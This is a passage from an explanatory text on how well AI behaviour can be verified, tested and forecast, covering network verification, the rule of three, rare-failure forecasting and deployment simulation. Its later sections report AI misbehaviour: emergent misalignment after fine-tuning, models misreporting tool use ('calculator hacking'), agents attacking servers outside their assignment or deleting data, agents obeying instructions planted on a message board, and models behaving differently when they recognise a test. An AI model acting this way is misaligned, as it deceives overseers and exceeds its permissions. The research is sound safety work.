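Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the ReLU is active and passes the sum on. If the sum is negative, the ReLU is inactive and passes on zero. Once a verifier has fixed which ReLUs are active, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard algorithms can quickly find its highest and lowest values.

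A toy network estimates the delay, in minutes, for a trip that starts *t* hours after 8 a.m., for any start up to 6 p.m. One ReLU computes max(0, 6 − *t*), for morning traffic that clears. Another computes max(0, *t* − 4), for evening traffic that builds up. The output is the morning value plus twice the evening value. A verifier can prove that the estimate never exceeds 12 minutes by checking four cases.

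| Morning ReLU | Evening ReLU | Possible values of *t* | Estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 4 | 6 − *t* | 6 |
| Active | Active | 4 to 6 | *t* − 2 | 4 |
| Inactive | Active | 6 to 10 | 2*t* − 8 | 12 |
| Inactive | Inactive | None | 0 | None |

These cases cover every start time, including the infinitely many that no test would try. But the proof applies only to the network's estimate, and a burst water main could still delay the van by an hour.

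With *n* ReLUs there may be 2^*n* cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Here the proposed solution is an input that violates the property, and we can check it by running the network on it. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for all of them.

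Network verification is this hard because ReLUs can compute logical operations. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − *x* means "not *x*", and 1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y* − *z*) equals 1 if at least one of *x*, *y* and *z* is true, and 0 if none is. These pieces can be combined to turn any list of logical conditions into a network whose output counts how many of them hold. A few extra units can keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A quick method for determining whether the output can reach the full count would then quickly determine whether all the conditions can hold at once. Whether they can is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Nobody has found a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

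NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many useful cases are much easier. Katz and colleagues built a verifier, Reluplex, that avoids most of the splitting. It starts with trial values that may break some of the ReLU equations, then repairs those equations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when the repairs don't work, and it can often ignore many ReLUs.

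"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" describes tests of a verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and recommend either a turn or no change. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which can each be active or inactive, so checking every combination would mean 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Earlier verifiers had managed only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. It also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the advice. These proofs do not show that two aircraft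 will never collide, because that also depends on the sensors and on how the aircraft respond to the advice.

Verifiers have since attempted much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest with 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each (weights and similar adjustable numbers), were among the smaller entries. The largest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A network's inclusion shows only that someone proposed it as a challenge, not that a verifier proved anything about it.

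The type of network affects how hard it is to verify, as does the number of parameters. Language models are transformers, which use more complicated operations than the ReLU. The contest included two vision transformers with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, which their designers had made shallow and narrow so that verifiers would have some chance of succeeding. Large language models have billions of parameters or more. The properties being verified are also modest. For the vision transformers, a verifier has to show that changing every pixel of one particular image by at most 1/255 of its range can't change the label. The two networks label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly, so one of them could provably give the same label to every such variation of an image and still be wrong.

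Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. The proof may assume exact arithmetic, but a real computer keeps a limited number of digits, so a result very close to a boundary can fall on the wrong side. The organisers tightened their rules on such borderline counterexamples for 2026, but Ladner and colleagues concede that no rule removes the problem completely. Verifiers can also have faults of their own. The contest gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Building verifiers may be getting easier. A team at Stony Brook University used an AI coding assistant to write vibecheck, the tool in second place, in two months.

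### A verified operating system kernel

In its reply, CSER cited an operating system as a success of formal verification. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and which programs may communicate. If the kernel is faulty, a fault in any other program may spread to the whole machine.

In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a proof that the seL4 kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The code therefore never crashes or writes to memory outside the permitted area, whatever sequence of requests it receives. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of code, and a computer checked all of it. The work took about 20 person-years, with about 11 spent on proving the kernel and the rest on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Writing the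 kernel took a small fraction of that time.

The team stated that they had assumed the hardware worked, the compiler translated the C code correctly, and the start-up code and several hundred lines of lower-level code were right. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the assumption about the compiler there but not the one about the hardware. The proof also did not cover how long operations take, which an attacker can sometimes use to work out secret data.

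The engineers designed seL4 with the proof in mind, kept it small, and could write an exact specification of every operation. A trained network has none of these advantages, but the delivery firm could use the same approach on the conventional software around its model. The filter that blocks offers above £80 might be only 50 lines long. A proof that every offer must pass through the filter before it reaches a driver would hold even if the firm replaced the model every week.

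### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world, and not only about its outputs. Melo and colleagues present their result as support for Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a broader programme under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

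- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a specification of which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a proven limit on the probability that it fails.

The firm could apply this to its chilled medicines. The world model might include the rule that a sealed cool box stays below 8 degrees for five hours if the van's air is no warmer than 35 degrees. The specification would require every medicine to stay below 8 degrees until delivery. If the scaffolding rejects any route that keeps a box in the van for more than four hours, a verifier could prove that the agent's plans meet the specification.

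If a driver leaves a lid open, the medicine spoils even though the proof contains no error, because the world model assumed a sealed box. The main objection to the programme is that a proof can only show what follows from a description of the world, and people have to check by measurement whether that description is true. The firm can test a thousand boxes and become very confident about them, but its guarantee about real medicines is then only as strong as those tests. Adding the lid to the model would deal with this failure but leave others, just as adding rules to a specification did.

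The approach doesn't require a perfect model. A model can allow for a wide range of possibilities, such as any box losing its lid for ten minutes, and a proof that covers the whole range will still hold despite many errors of detail. The system can also compare the model with events and switch to a simple, safe procedure when the two don't match. These measures are most convincing for a narrow physical process with a few quantities that sensors can track. They are much harder to apply to a routing agent whose results depend on what drivers and rival firms decide, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of those decisions. If the model allows for every possible reaction, the verifier may be unable to approve any plan.

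The firm might therefore put a thermometer in each box and have the scaffolding order the driver back to the depot when the thermometer reads 7 degrees, whatever the world model predicts. Engineers could prove that the scaffolding sends the order within a second of the reading, but not that the driver will obey it.

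## What tests reveal about behaviour in use

Where the delivery firm has no proof, it can run its agent on practice deliveries and count the failures. Suppose the agent plans 600 practice deliveries of chilled medicines, and all of them arrive within four hours. That record is good evidence, but the agent's true failure rate could still be higher than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

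Suppose each test fails with the same unknown probability *p*, and the result of one test has no effect on the others. The chance that all *n* tests pass is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the more surprising a clean record becomes. If we call a record surprising when its chance is below 5%, the highest failure rate still compatible with *n* clean tests is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

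Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 600 clean deliveries, the firm can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/600, or one late medicine in 200.

The same limit allows far more failures when a model has very many users. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which at a billion uses a day would mean 300,000 failures a day. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true number may be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests.

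Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software such as aircraft controls, where a typical target is at most one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

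Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years. The company would probably have changed the software by then.

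Testing is much more useful when failures are less serious or a higher failure rate is acceptable. A firm that can tolerate one late parcel in 100 needs only about 300 trials with no late parcels.

### Why AI tests may not resemble use

The rule of three applies to later use only if users present the system with the same mix of situations as the tests. AI developers often choose test questions because they are difficult or dangerous. Such tests may overstate the failure rate in ordinary use, or miss an everyday situation that nobody thought to include.

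Even a perfectly representative test can go out of date. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that the data a system receives may drift, people may find new uses for it, and users may change their behaviour in response to its outputs. Suppose the firm tests its agent on last spring's orders and drivers' replies. Once it is in use, drivers may notice that the agent raises its price after two refusals and start refusing every first offer. The test data can't contain this reaction because the agent caused it. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

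The other assumption is that the tests are independent. Suppose a developer writes 50 basic questions and produces 200 variations of each, making 10,000 tests. If every variation of a question gets the same result, the developer really has 50 tests, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 6% instead of 0.03%. In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

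where *m* is the number of variations per question and *r* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 tests are worth about 100.

Failures in use may also happen at the same time. A million copies of a model have the same weights, so they may all mishandle the same new form of address on the same morning, whereas when one driver is tired, the others are not necessarily tired too. Butler and Finelli raised a related objection to aircraft software in which several teams write separate versions and a vote among the versions determines the output. The calculated reliability is high if the versions fail independently, but engineers can't confirm that they do at such low failure rates without the impossibly long tests they were trying to avoid.

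### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A simple pass or fail discards some information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request in one test but would have answered it once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures that have not yet appeared. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has five steps:

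1. Draw a sample of queries, and estimate each one's elicitation probability, *p*. Testers can collect many answers to the query, or calculate the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful text.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and record what fraction of the queries scored at least as high as each. In a sample of 1,000, the highest score has a fraction of one in 1,000, and the tenth highest has one in 100.
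4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithms of the fractions.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the resulting score back to a probability.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods and record temperatures. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel type, for which the line in step 4 should be roughly straight.

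A straight line means that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold. In the invented example below, that factor is two-thirds. The developer has measured the first two rows and forecast the others.

| How rare the query is | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
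| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The most dangerous query in the developer's sample of 1,000 works once in 10,000 attempts. Among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one that works about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

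Across all settings, the forecasts' average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the rest must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand. A developer could use such a forecast to decide where to investigate further, but it would be a weak basis for promising that a failure won't happen.

Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to estimate the chance that at least one future query will exceed a chosen level of risk. The calculation multiplies the probabilities for separate queries, so it assumes that the queries arrive independently.

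Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same population, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may use it in new settings. Their experiments extended the line by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas a developer with 1,000 tests and a billion daily uses would have to extend it by a factor of a million.

### Scaling laws and particular abilities

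Forecasts are often most accurate for quantities averaged over many cases, such as training loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next fragment of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Ten times as many parameters lowered it by about 16%, given enough data and computing power. OpenAI stated in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

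Predicting a model's abilities from its loss is harder. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, raising its accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate on the task from 12% to 82%. Someone who measured only completed tasks might see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump. Trends can even reverse. OpenAI reported that larger models had done worse than smaller ones on a test of judging whether a bet was sensible given what the gambler knew at the time, until GPT-4 did much better.

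OpenAI predicted fairly well how GPT-4 would perform on a set of programming problems by extrapolating from smaller models. This required a measure that improved smoothly and a task chosen in advance, so the same method can't predict a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning models, which means training them further on a smaller, specialised dataset, unexpectedly changed their general behaviour. They called this emergent misalignment. Developers had already trained the models to behave well, and the new examples showed an assistant writing code with security flaws.

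*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A developer who tested such a model only on programming would have missed most of the change.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, which did not have this effect. In another control, they kept the vulnerable code but presented it as educational, for example as material a teacher might show a class. This removed most of the effect, so the flaws in the code could not fully explain it. The assistant's apparent intention also seemed to matter.

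Later researchers have produced the effect with training data on other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports tests of three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject, with eight answers per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. Fine-tuning also made the models more likely to prefer the misaligned answer in fixed pairs of answers, including pairs the researchers had not used to select the examples.

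But the effect is far from universal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found it consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mainly at the largest sizes. In another study, Dickson found misalignment in well under 1% of answers, though this was about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. Dickson's models also became significantly more misaligned after training on the educational version of the code, which weakens the case that intention explains the effect.

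These rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models, data and questions. Researchers can now make the useful pattern prediction that training a model to do harm in one narrow area may make it harmful elsewhere. They are much less successful at predicting which models will change and by how much, so after fine-tuning a model, a developer still has to test it on many subjects besides the one it was trained for.

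### Simulating a release

Developers can make tests resemble use by drawing them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company samples recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content that OpenAI's rules forbid or deception about the use of tools. The proportion of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real conversations and compares the rates.

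The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the observed rates. However, they had updated the simulation software after the model's release, so the forecasts, though blind, were not strictly made in advance.

When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, cover only some categories of misbehaviour. In those categories, the usual tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the simulation was right 92% of the time.

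The forecast and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model, so a forecast that nothing will change could also produce a high correlation. When Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with that forecast for GPT-5.4, the simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories and had no overall advantage. It was more useful where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with better results in 8 of those 11 categories.

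The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked caused less error, at least between these fairly similar models.

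Simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later check showed that an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before the release. That is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the fault was fairly common. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%, yet in a day of a billion conversations it would happen about 100 times.

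OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its next family of models, includes forecasts for the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected about as much forbidden content overall as from GPT-5.5. It predicted that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that improper responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it had since changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with what happened. Those earlier forecasts therefore give outsiders little reason to trust the new ones.

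OpenAI could still check how well the simulation reproduced the behaviour of GPT-5.5, a model already in use. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. The simulation therefore reproduced the service fairly well, but a forecast for a new model must also allow for changes in how people use it.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. If the new routing agent offers a driver £58 and the old one offered £62, the records don't contain the driver's reply to £58. Letting the new agent make real offers would defeat the purpose of testing it before release. OpenAI therefore uses a language model to simulate the tools' replies, using the original records and a copy of the files the agent was working on. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose the simulated one 42% of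 the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

With this method, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 when employees used it for programming. It reports that monitoring during internal use found increases similar in size to those it had predicted. This is one of the better confirmations of the method so far, although some of the simulated tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of the same model.

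The bank Nubank uses simulation more modestly, to decide which versions of its customer-service agents to try with real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank runs these agents against simulated customers, with software simulating the replies of the bank's tools. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests caught faulty tool requests and a server that lacked the component for reading them. Nubank does not expect the simulations to reproduce real service exactly.

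### From one model to many agents

A test of an agent can give very different results when the setting changes slightly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which agents faced extremely difficult hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking a nearby server outside their assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

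Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the warning. The institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not state whether the internet was off limits, Astra targeted outside systems in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. No real systems were at risk. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it's unclear how often it would do the same outside a test.

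OpenAI also simulated Astra on 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Graders flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. They placed no action by either model in the most severe category, which is for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks, even if the tasks were independent, the simulation was accurate and the graders missed nothing.

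Such figures describe agents working separately. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, says each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation to the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, finds it very difficult to ensure that test results are a good guide to behaviour in other settings. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue some goal beyond the task.

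OpenAI has begun to test how its agents respond to one another. In one test, an agent with a browsing task could find a message board where instructions, apparently from other agents, encouraged it to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed them in none. Because the messages were fixed in advance, the test could not show what happens when agents answer each other. In internal testing, OpenAI had also noticed communication between agents working for the same user, but it says its measurements do not cover this.

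The delivery firm has the same difficulty with the market for drivers. It can test a new agent against a year of recorded prices, but rival agents set some of those prices in response to the firm's old agent. To test the new agent properly, the firm would also have to simulate its rivals, and they may replace their own agents next month.

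## Why knowing the parts may not be enough to predict the whole

Suppose the delivery firm's rivals all gave it exact copies of their agents and promised not to change them. The firm would know every piece of software in the market, but it might still be unable to predict Tuesday's prices. Writers on complex systems give several reasons for this, often without distinguishing them. Small errors in measuring the starting conditions may grow until the forecast is useless. Running the process may be the quickest way to learn its outcome. Parts that each work properly may combine in a way nobody considered. The forecaster may also not know everything that affects the outcome. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

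### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different ones, even though exact rules determine every step. A simple example is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. Two starting numbers that differ by one millionth stay close for a while and then move far apart.

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 |
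|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.600002 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.201024 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 0.432768 |
| 18 | 0.2 | 0.462144 |
| 19 | 0.4 | 0.924288 |

Let *δ* be the error in measuring the starting state, and *Δ* the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. While the error is small, it grows exponentially, so after time *t* it is about *δe*^(*λt*). The number *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast it grows. The forecast stops being useful when *δe*^(*λt*) = *Δ*, which gives

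*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

If the error doubles at each step, *λ* is ln 2, or about 0.69. A forecaster whose initial error is one millionth of the tolerable error can then predict about 20 steps ahead. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only about 10 steps, and the next 10 would need another thousandfold improvement.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this effect in the early 1960s, when he restarted a weather simulation using numbers from a printout. He typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127, and the simulated weather soon looked nothing like the earlier run. Meteorologists now generally put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

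Averages often remain predictable long after particular states become unpredictable. In the doubling example, the numbers average 0.5 over a long run from almost any starting point. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10^25 air molecules. Their individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature is steady enough for a thermostat to control. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 3 July 2040, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Climate scientists can also estimate how much the planet will warm from extra carbon dioxide, because the average temperature depends much more on sunlight and atmospheric gases than on the exact state of today's winds.

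This helps only if the forecaster needs an average. An average can also shift when conditions change, such as when a new competitor enters the market.

### Processes without a shortcut

A saver can calculate what £100 will be worth after 30 years at 3% interest as 100 × 1.03^30, without working through each year. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many processes allow no such shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after a million steps than to work through them all. Even perfect knowledge of the starting state would not provide a shortcut, so this problem is separate from chaos.

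Wolfram based the idea on experiments with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the result for each of the eight possible colour combinations of three cells, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Some soon produce a blank or repeating pattern. Others produce patterns that look random, and rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can.

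Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, ask whether a less detailed description of these automata might be easier to predict. They group neighbouring cells into blocks and give each block a single value, which throws away information. They look for a new rule that works on the blocks alone. The new rule is acceptable if running the original automaton and then grouping the cells always gives the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the new rule.

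Rule 146, which produces a seemingly random pattern, shows how this can work. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. Under rule 146, three neighbouring cells are all black only if they and the cell on either side of them were black one step earlier. For a block to be black after three steps, nine cells in a row, or three blocks, must be black at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black. Rule 128 does allow a shortcut, because solid black regions shrink by one block at each end per step, so it is possible to calculate when a region will vanish.

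They found less detailed descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether the other 16 failed for some deep reason or because trying larger blocks required more computing power than they had. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes from this work that a predictive theory may depend simply on finding the right level of description.

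That goes somewhat further than the results. A less detailed description isn't necessarily predictable, since some complex rules turned into other complex rules. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that anyone had proved irreducible, and the predictable description that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is trivial. It records only whether a block of five cells has the pattern white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces this pattern, so it can appear only in the starting state. Still, a designer who only needed to avoid that pattern would have a complete guarantee, without being able to predict anything else about the automaton.

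A designer can also predict what a program will do by running a copy of it. Irreducibility means the copy can't skip any steps, but it can go through them sooner than the original. The firm's agent may take three hours to fill its routes because it has to wait for drivers to reply, while a copy with simulated drivers could finish in a few minutes. The copy predicts the original well only if it receives the inputs that the original will later receive.

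### Accidents from interaction

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will sooner or later have a serious accident however carefully people run them. These systems have interactive complexity, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so each event leads to the next too quickly, and with too little slack, for people to step in. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, though they may be rare.

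His leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show that the reactor's cooling system held plenty of water. The operators therefore cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted.

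Perrow argued that each fault was fairly ordinary and that no one could have expected the operators to understand the combination in time. He also thought that people on the spot need freedom to improvise because such plants are complex, but need to follow strict procedures set from above because the plants are tightly coupled. He doubted that an organisation could do both.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations with few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Carrier crews follow strict rank in routine work, but when flying becomes intense, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. These organisations also encourage staff to report small errors before these combine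 with others.

The history of the valve at Three Mile Island supports this reply. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake could be much more dangerous under other conditions. The company had still not sent new instructions to the operators at Three Mile Island when their valve stuck. People could therefore have foreseen at least this combination of faults, because most of it had already happened.

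The record of high-reliability organisations doesn't settle the dispute, because researchers chose to study them partly for having had few accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better than high-reliability theory did.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she agrees with Perrow that nobody can establish a system's safety by examining its parts one at a time, since accidents can happen when every part works as designed. She argues that designers can state the constraints the system must respect, such as keeping a reactor core under water, without having to foresee every sequence of events. They then check that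 somebody or something is responsible for enforcing each constraint, can act in time and receives accurate information.

Three Mile Island fails this check in several places. The indicator light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position, and no instrument directly measured the water level above the core. The manufacturer had learned about the danger from Davis-Besse, but there was no reliable procedure for warning other plants. An engineer could have found these gaps without imagining the accident that later exposed them. However, Leveson's method depends on listing the right constraints, so it is also limited by the difficulty of writing a complete specification.

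Leveson and colleagues also argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that air traffic control isn't a good counterexample to Perrow, because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the ways one sector can affect another, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake.

The economist Herbert Simon explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why such divisions help. He called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run responds to the others only through totals or averages. For example, heat spreads quickly within an office but slowly through the walls between offices. An engineer predicting the temperature of one office an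 hour from now can mostly ignore the others. Predicting it for tomorrow requires the average temperature of each of the other offices, but not the temperature of every desk.

Dividing a system into modules also reduces the number of interactions to check. If any two of 100 components can affect each other, there are 4,950 pairs to check. If the designers group the components into ten modules of ten, with a single connection between each pair of modules, there are 495 interactions to check, 450 within modules and 45 between them. This reduction disappears if the components can also interact in other ways, for example because they all rely on the same power supply.

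### The Fragile Families Challenge

Even a forecaster with unlimited computing power needs the relevant facts. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which social scientists tested how well they could predict life outcomes from very detailed data. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, for which researchers interviewed the families and visited some of their homes. The Challenge used 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the period from the child's birth to age nine.

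The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The 160 teams received these outcomes for half of the families and built models to predict them for the rest. This was easier than a true forecast, because the teams had some data from the year they were predicting. The organisers scored the final models on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen, using the measure

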